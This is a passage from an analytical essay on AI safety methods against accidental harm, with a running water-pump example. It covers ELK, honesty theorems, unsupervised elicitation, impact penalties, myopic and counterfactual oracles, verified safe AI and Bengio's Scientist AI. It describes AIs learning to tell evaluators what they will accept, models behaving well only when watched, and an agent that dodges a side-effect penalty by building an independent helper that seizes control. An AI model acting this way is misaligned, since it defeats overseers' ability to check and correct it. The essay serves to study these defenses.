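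The second reason is weaker than it looks for cryptographic triggers. The engineers can choose two large primes themselves, multiply them, and design a simulated machine that turns harmful when it reads those primes. They can run the trigger because they know the primes, but the AI can't. A computer could generate thousands of such training cases in an afternoon. Nothing similar works for an event nobody has thought of. Even if the engineers listed 100 ordinary triggers, trained the reporter on 80 and tested it on the other 20, they would only be testing it on triggers that people had thought of.

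Christiano, Cotra and Xu also deliberately leave out something very close to a vulnerable state. They want honest answers only to questions whose meaning is already clear to people, and they don't expect the AI to mention that somebody's neurons are full of tiny machines that could influence them but are doing very little now. They hope to handle such cases by relying on their rarity. In their example, a marketer picks one advertisement from many because it will make the viewer devote himself to paperclips five years later. All the advertisements seem equally good to the viewer beforehand. If he could compare his possible future selves, he would find that only one cares about paperclips, and could discount that one's opinion.

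Choosing at random among actions that look equally good could help prevent accidents if few of those actions are vulnerable, since it would then usually avoid the vulnerable ones. It does little if vulnerable actions are common, or if the task itself favours them, as it did when removing a slow check saved electricity.

### Where ELK research stands in 2026

The ELK report expressed hope for significant progress by the end of 2022, but four years later the clearest result is negative. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method that judges an AI only by its behaviour can guarantee honesty, even if all feedback during training is correct.

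One of their examples is an AI that learns to say whether code is correct, with a human engineer supplying the labels. It may learn to predict whether the code works or to predict what the engineer would say. Write U for the first goal and V for the second. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training, then

the best answers under U and V are the same in every training situation.

A training method that does not distinguish between equally capable AIs may therefore produce one that pursues V. The difference appears when the AI meets a bug too subtle for the engineer to catch. If the engineer does make mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, the result is worse, because every AI that performs as well as possible then pursues V.

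The theorem doesn't show how often training goes wrong, and it assumes that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables. It doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model or otherwise favour honest models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a model during training how reliable its evaluator is, over a range of evaluators, and then asking for answers that would satisfy an ideal one. This isn't clearly such a method, because a model could still take "ideal" to mean the best evaluator it had encountered. *Split Personality Training* (2026) does use the model's internal state, by training a second persona within the model to report on it. Other researchers train separate decoders that translate internal activity into text.

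*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that several methods for getting truthful answers without reliable human labels did badly on more realistic tests. Some of these methods search for patterns inside the model that behave consistently, as truth should. Others train the model on easy questions in the hope that it will also answer hard ones truthfully. On school mathematics problems, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that some character agreed with one of the solutions. Adding stray exclamation marks usually lowered accuracy by less than five points. The methods tended to find whichever feature was most prominent in the model, which often wasn't truth.

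Another of their tests resembles the search for vulnerable states, where nearly all the practice cases would be safe because vulnerable states are presumably rare. The methods had to pick out malicious sequences of computer commands after practising on sets of examples in which 99 or 100 percent were safe. The score was the chance of ranking a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one, so guessing would earn 0.5. The only method to score above 0.75 ignored the practice examples and trained on simple comparisons of numbers instead. It scored 0.87 with a large model but only 0.67 with a smaller one.

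ARC itself has moved on to a broader question, how to predict a network's behaviour from its weights. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate the chance of a catastrophic action without having seen one, and then to train the model until the estimate is low. The guiding rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles what one has seen. Suppose each whole number up to 2^30 scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Somebody checks 1,000 of them and the scores add up to 40. Ordinary sampling estimates the average score of all the numbers as

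40/1,000 = 0.04.

ARC's method starts from the assumption that the two scores are equally common and independent of each other, so the unchecked numbers add nothing, and the estimate is

40/2^30 ≈ 0.00000004.

If the assumption is wrong, ARC expects that the reason can be found and used to improve the estimate. This caution is appropriate for a model that may have learned to behave well whenever someone is watching.

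In the part of the plan closest to ELK, ARC hoped to learn why a model's results normally look good and to flag results that look good for some other reason, such as a tampered camera. Nobody has yet turned this into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the work is mostly on hold. ARC also thinks that reliable methods will have to follow a network throughout its training, because the workings of a finished network could be as hard to read as an encrypted message. Such methods would be hard to apply to a pump controller that arrives as a finished design, unless somebody had recorded how the AI produced it.

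Christiano, who returned to run ARC in 2026, gives the organization about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers redundant. In *Returning to ARC*, he says that everything a network does very likely has an explanation, but he thinks the chance that people can find those explanations in practice is less than 50 percent. If the approach fails, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

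### When the AI doesn't know either

Perfect honesty wouldn't prevent accidents that the AI hasn't foreseen. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) illustrates this limit with a small experiment in which language models read a description of an ant walking across a grid and a claim about where it ended up. On short walks, a probe that read the model's internal activity scored 0.70 at judging the claim, compared with 0.59 for the model's own answer and 0.5 for guessing. The model had partly worked out the position without showing it in its answer. On walks too long for the model to follow, the probe scored 0.58 and the answer 0.54, so there was almost no hidden knowledge to elicit.

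The same paper warns that researchers can easily mistake other signals for hidden knowledge. When models wrote free answers, a simple classifier using ten features of the visible text did at least as well as probes of the models' internal activity.

An "I don't know" would help the water engineers, but current methods are bad at producing it. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling ones to the opinions, so the mathematics should account for nearly all the variation in scores. It accounted for less than 60 percent with every method that worked without proper labels, and equal confidence in both would give 50 percent. They concede that the mixture is artificial. Still, a reporter that is as confident in its guesses as in its knowledge would confidently pass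 the pump controller even if it were guessing.

### Refusing what people cannot understand

If the engineers treat "I don't know" as a no, they refuse whatever the AI can't assess. Under a stricter rule, they would refuse whatever people don't understand. That rule requires no progress on ELK and would have stopped the pump controller, but Gao faults it for tying the AI to the pace of human science.

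How much the rule costs depends on the job. In the earlier example, the water company gave up seven percentage points of savings by doing without the incomprehensible controller. If its electricity bill is £10 million a year, that comes to £700,000. Suppose an accident would cost £500 million. Refusal then pays whenever the yearly chance of an accident exceeds

700,000 / 500,000,000 = 0.14%,

or about one in 700. The company may draw the line in the wrong place, though, because the neighbour bears most of the damage. If the company expects to pay only a tenth of it, the controller looks worthwhile at up to 1.4 percent.

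Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered avoiding AI that chooses incomprehensible plans, and saw a similar difficulty. If such plans work very well, someone will have a strong incentive to use them, whatever careful developers do. A rule that one company adopts voluntarily protects people only from that company's AI.

The rule also needs to apply to a sensible unit. A controller might change its settings five times a second. If an engineer needs a minute to think about each change, human approval is 300 times too slow. People would instead have to understand the rule that generates the changes, but they could do that without knowing its consequences. Robert Tappan Morris understood every line of his worm and was badly wrong about how fast it would spread. If the pump controller's pressure rule had been printed on one page, the engineers might well have read it, found it reasonable and approved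 it. Understanding it would have made them more likely to ask what it would do in a larger network, which is valuable but not a guarantee.

### A detector for new agents

For weak optimizers, Gao suggests training a model to recognize the creation of agents and making the AI avoid it, since many of the dangerous actions involve building another agent. Gao calls this a hack and admits that it depends on people understanding what they are looking for. It might still be enough when the AI isn't searching hard for ways around it.

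The arithmetic of best-of-n shows why the strength of the search matters. If q is again the share of candidate actions that are vulnerable, and the detector misses a fraction m of them, the earlier limit of nq on the chance that the AI chooses a vulnerable action falls to

n · mq.

With n = 100 and m = 1 percent, this equals q. So even if the score always favoured actions the detector missed, the AI would do no worse than one that chose at random with no detector. With n = 100 million, the same detector would guarantee nothing.

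If unintended agents are rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one design in 10,000 contains such an agent, and the detector catches 99 percent of these but also flags 1 percent of the harmless designs. Out of a million designs, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag about 10,000. After 50 false alarms in a row, an engineer will not check the next alarm very carefully.

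A detector of agents also doesn't reveal an agent's real target, which is what the water engineers needed to know. They already knew they were installing a controller. A detector would be more useful against the paperclip script, which the user could easily mistake for a harmless list of commands. It would help less against a self-copying text or a microbe, because selection may produce the optimizer several generations after the detector has examined the original.

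### Penalties on side effects

Engineers could avoid having to define an agent if they penalized large changes of any kind. The difficulty is to say what counts as large without listing everything people care about. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed to measure how much an action changes the AI's own ability to reach other goals. Take a set of such auxiliary goals, which may be random. Let Q_i(s, a) be how well the AI could pursue goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. If R is the reward for the task, the AI maximizes

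R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅).

The number λ sets how cautious the AI is. Breaking something usually makes some goals harder to reach, and seizing resources makes many goals easier, so both are penalized. Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds. In one, the quickest route required pushing a box into a corner where it could not be retrieved, and the penalized agent took a longer route that avoided this. A 2020 follow-up study found that a single random auxiliary goal was enough to prevent many side effects in a more complicated game.

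An invented version of the water company illustrates what the formula detects. The two auxiliary goals are to fill the northern reservoir and to fill the southern one, and λ is 50.

| Action | Saving (%) | Ability: north | Ability: south | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| New bearings | 2 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Controller that obeys the AI | 12 | 16 | 15 | 27.5 | −15.5 |
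| Controller that ignores the AI | 12 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 0.5 | 11.5 |

The penalty stops the AI from building a controller it could command, because that controller would give it a great deal of power over both reservoirs. The AI instead builds an independent controller, which gives it hardly any power.

Stuart Armstrong, an Oracle AI researcher, turned this weakness into a general objection in *Subagents and impact measures* (2020). The penalty applies only to the original agent, which can build a second one with the same main goal and no penalty. If the second agent obeyed the first, the first agent's abilities would grow and so would its penalty. The first agent therefore builds a helper that ignores its other instructions, or even restrains it just enough to cancel any advantage it has gained. The helper can then take over every pump in the country while the penalty stays near zero, because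 the first agent can reach its auxiliary goals about as well as if it had done nothing.

Armstrong's agent exploits the loophole on purpose. The table suggests that an AI could also do so unintentionally, because an independent helper scores better than an obedient one. Penalizing the abilities of every agent in the world would close the loophole, but the engineers would again have to define an agent, and they would need a world model that predicts what the helper will do. A machine that stays dormant until a trigger the model doesn't simulate would not change any Q_i, so it would incur no penalty.

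The method still helps somewhat against accidents. It makes an AI prefer new bearings to any ambitious scheme that depends on its own actions, and an AI that attempts less has fewer opportunities to trigger an optimizer.

### Removing the motive

Another approach aims to remove the AI's incentive to influence the world outside its box. Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter described such a system in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020). Their boxed myopic AI works with a human operator in a sealed room. The operator makes requests and enters rewards, and the AI maximizes only the rewards of the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, so nothing the operator later does outside with the AI's answers can affect those rewards.

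Two answers that would earn the same reward in the room are therefore equally good to the AI, even if one of them would later wreck the world. The AI has nothing to gain from persuading the operator to act for it outside. Cohen and colleagues proved that the AI's world model eventually stops treating its rewards as dependent on outside events. The proof assumes that a model which tracks the outside world needs more memory than one that doesn't, and training favours models that use less. Because the result only holds eventually, the theorem doesn't rule out the AI being dangerous early on.

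Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, from *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), which he wrote with Xavier O'Rorke, removes the motive for self-fulfilling predictions. Every so often a random event E erases the oracle's answer before anybody reads it. A machine then waits to see what happens and scores the answer automatically. When E doesn't occur, people read the answer and the oracle gets a fixed reward of zero. If S measures how accurate the answer a is for the outcome y, the expected reward is

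Pr(E) · E[S(a, y) | E].

The oracle is rewarded only for being right in cases where nobody sees its answer, so it has no reason to choose an answer for its influence. For the bank whose depositors panic when they read a high forecast, it would give the chance of failure in a year when nobody sees a forecast. If that chance is 2 percent, depositors read "2 percent" and stay calm.

This makes the oracle less useful. It can't forecast the effects of its own advice, and if erasures happen once in a thousand questions, it gets scored feedback on only one answer in a thousand. Someone also has to build an automatic scorer, which is easy for a forecast of tomorrow's rainfall but much harder for a pump design.

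The water story suggests that removing the motive doesn't remove the accident. The engineers could have got the same design from a boxed myopic AI rewarded by its operator for passing thousands of simulated droughts, or from a counterfactual oracle with those simulations as the scorer. Neither system would have wanted to drain the neighbour's reservoirs or had any reason to avoid draining them. The text predictor in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* also has no wants, but its answer still contains a script that could turn into an agent.

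These designs do remove one source of selection. An AI that gains from outside effects will favour answers that have them, which could multiply the base rate q many times over. Removing that motive still leaves q and any selection by the task itself. For example, an operator who rewards efficient designs still rewards designs that skip a slow check. The myopic AI's indifference to what happens after the episode is also a disadvantage for the engineers, since an AI that cared about those years might have looked for the fault.

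### Proving safety within a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, sets a higher standard than passing tests. Its framework has a world model, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier. The verifier must produce a proof, which anyone can check, that the AI or its product meets the specification in that world model. That year, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began a £59 million programme in this area, directed by Dalrymple.

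A proof can cover triggers that no simulation can. Suppose the engineers want to prove that a machine never opens the floodgates above a certain level, whatever numbers it reads. Those numbers include the factors of RSA-2048, which nobody knows. If the factors would make the machine open the floodgates above that level, the statement is false and no valid proof exists, so a sound verifier will never certify the machine. The verifier rejects whatever it can't prove, so it doesn't have to decide every case, which is impossible for programs in general.

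That disposes of Gao's worst case for machines simple enough to verify. The ordinary cases depend on the world model. Let ε be the proven upper limit on the probability of harm within the model. Let δ be the largest gap between the probability the model gives to any event and the true one. Then

true probability of harm ≤ ε + δ.

If the proof puts the risk at one in a million but the model may be off by one percentage point (δ), the guarantee only limits the risk to about 1 percent. A better proof doesn't help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty is in δ. The engineers can estimate δ for droughts and power cuts by comparing the model with past years. They can't do this for events that have never happened, and every world model leaves something out. A proof about the old water network would have been valid, and the region would still have drained the reservoirs when it joined the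 pipes.

The framework at least makes the assumption visible. If a certificate is issued "for the network as mapped in this file", the region can see that it should request a new one before it changes the map, which it could not learn from six years of smooth operation.

The engineers must also refuse any design that the verifier can't handle. They give up less this way than by insisting on human understanding, because people need to understand only the specification and the world model. Even that may be hard. The pump controller's specification, for example, would have had to mention the neighbours.

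### Bengio's Scientist AI

Few people could write out a world model of that quality by hand. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes having an AI learn one. Its "Scientist AI" has two parts. The first proposes theories that would explain the available data and gives each a probability. The second uses those theories to answer questions and states how uncertain it is. Neither part acts or pursues goals. People could use the system for research, or as a guard that estimates how likely another AI's action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

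Keeping several theories helps with uncertainty of a kind that a single world model hides. Suppose one theory of the water network has a probability of 98 percent and puts the chance of harm from the new controller at 0.1 percent. Another theory has 2 percent and puts it at 50 percent. Averaging gives

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.5 ≈ 1.1%,

so a guard with a limit of 1 percent would block the controller, even though the best theory by far considers it safe. A more cautious guard could go by the worst theory that is still plausible and report 50 percent. But if no theory on the list includes a merger of the pipes, both guards let the controller through.

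LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop the idea, gave further reasons for it in 2026 in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. One is the worry that an AI trained to pursue almost any goal will also seek power. Another is that ordinary language models aren't a safe alternative, because they learn from human text and may come to imitate human drives, including self-preservation, without anyone intending it. LawZero therefore wants a predictor with no stake in the outcome. These are good reasons to prefer a Scientist AI to an agent, but they concern dangerous motives. An engineer could still ask a disinterested predictor which pump design would save the most electricity.

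The guard also has to be honest, so the ELK problem applies here too. Friedl and colleagues state that their theorem applies to Scientist AI as well as to agents. If developers judged such a system only by its answers, it could learn to predict their verdicts instead of reporting its own theories. Bengio's design tries to avoid this by separating the theories from the answers. Researchers will have to test whether this separation survives large-scale training.

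A guard that kept running could also have checked the merger in the water story, which the region's engineers must have planned for months. If they had submitted the plan to the guard, as they would a new design from the AI, the plan would have included the trigger. The guard would then have needed only an ordinary theory of pipes and pressure to predict that the reservoirs would empty. This works for triggers that people bring about deliberately and slowly. It would not work for the publication of the factors of RSA-2048, because nobody will submit them for approval first.
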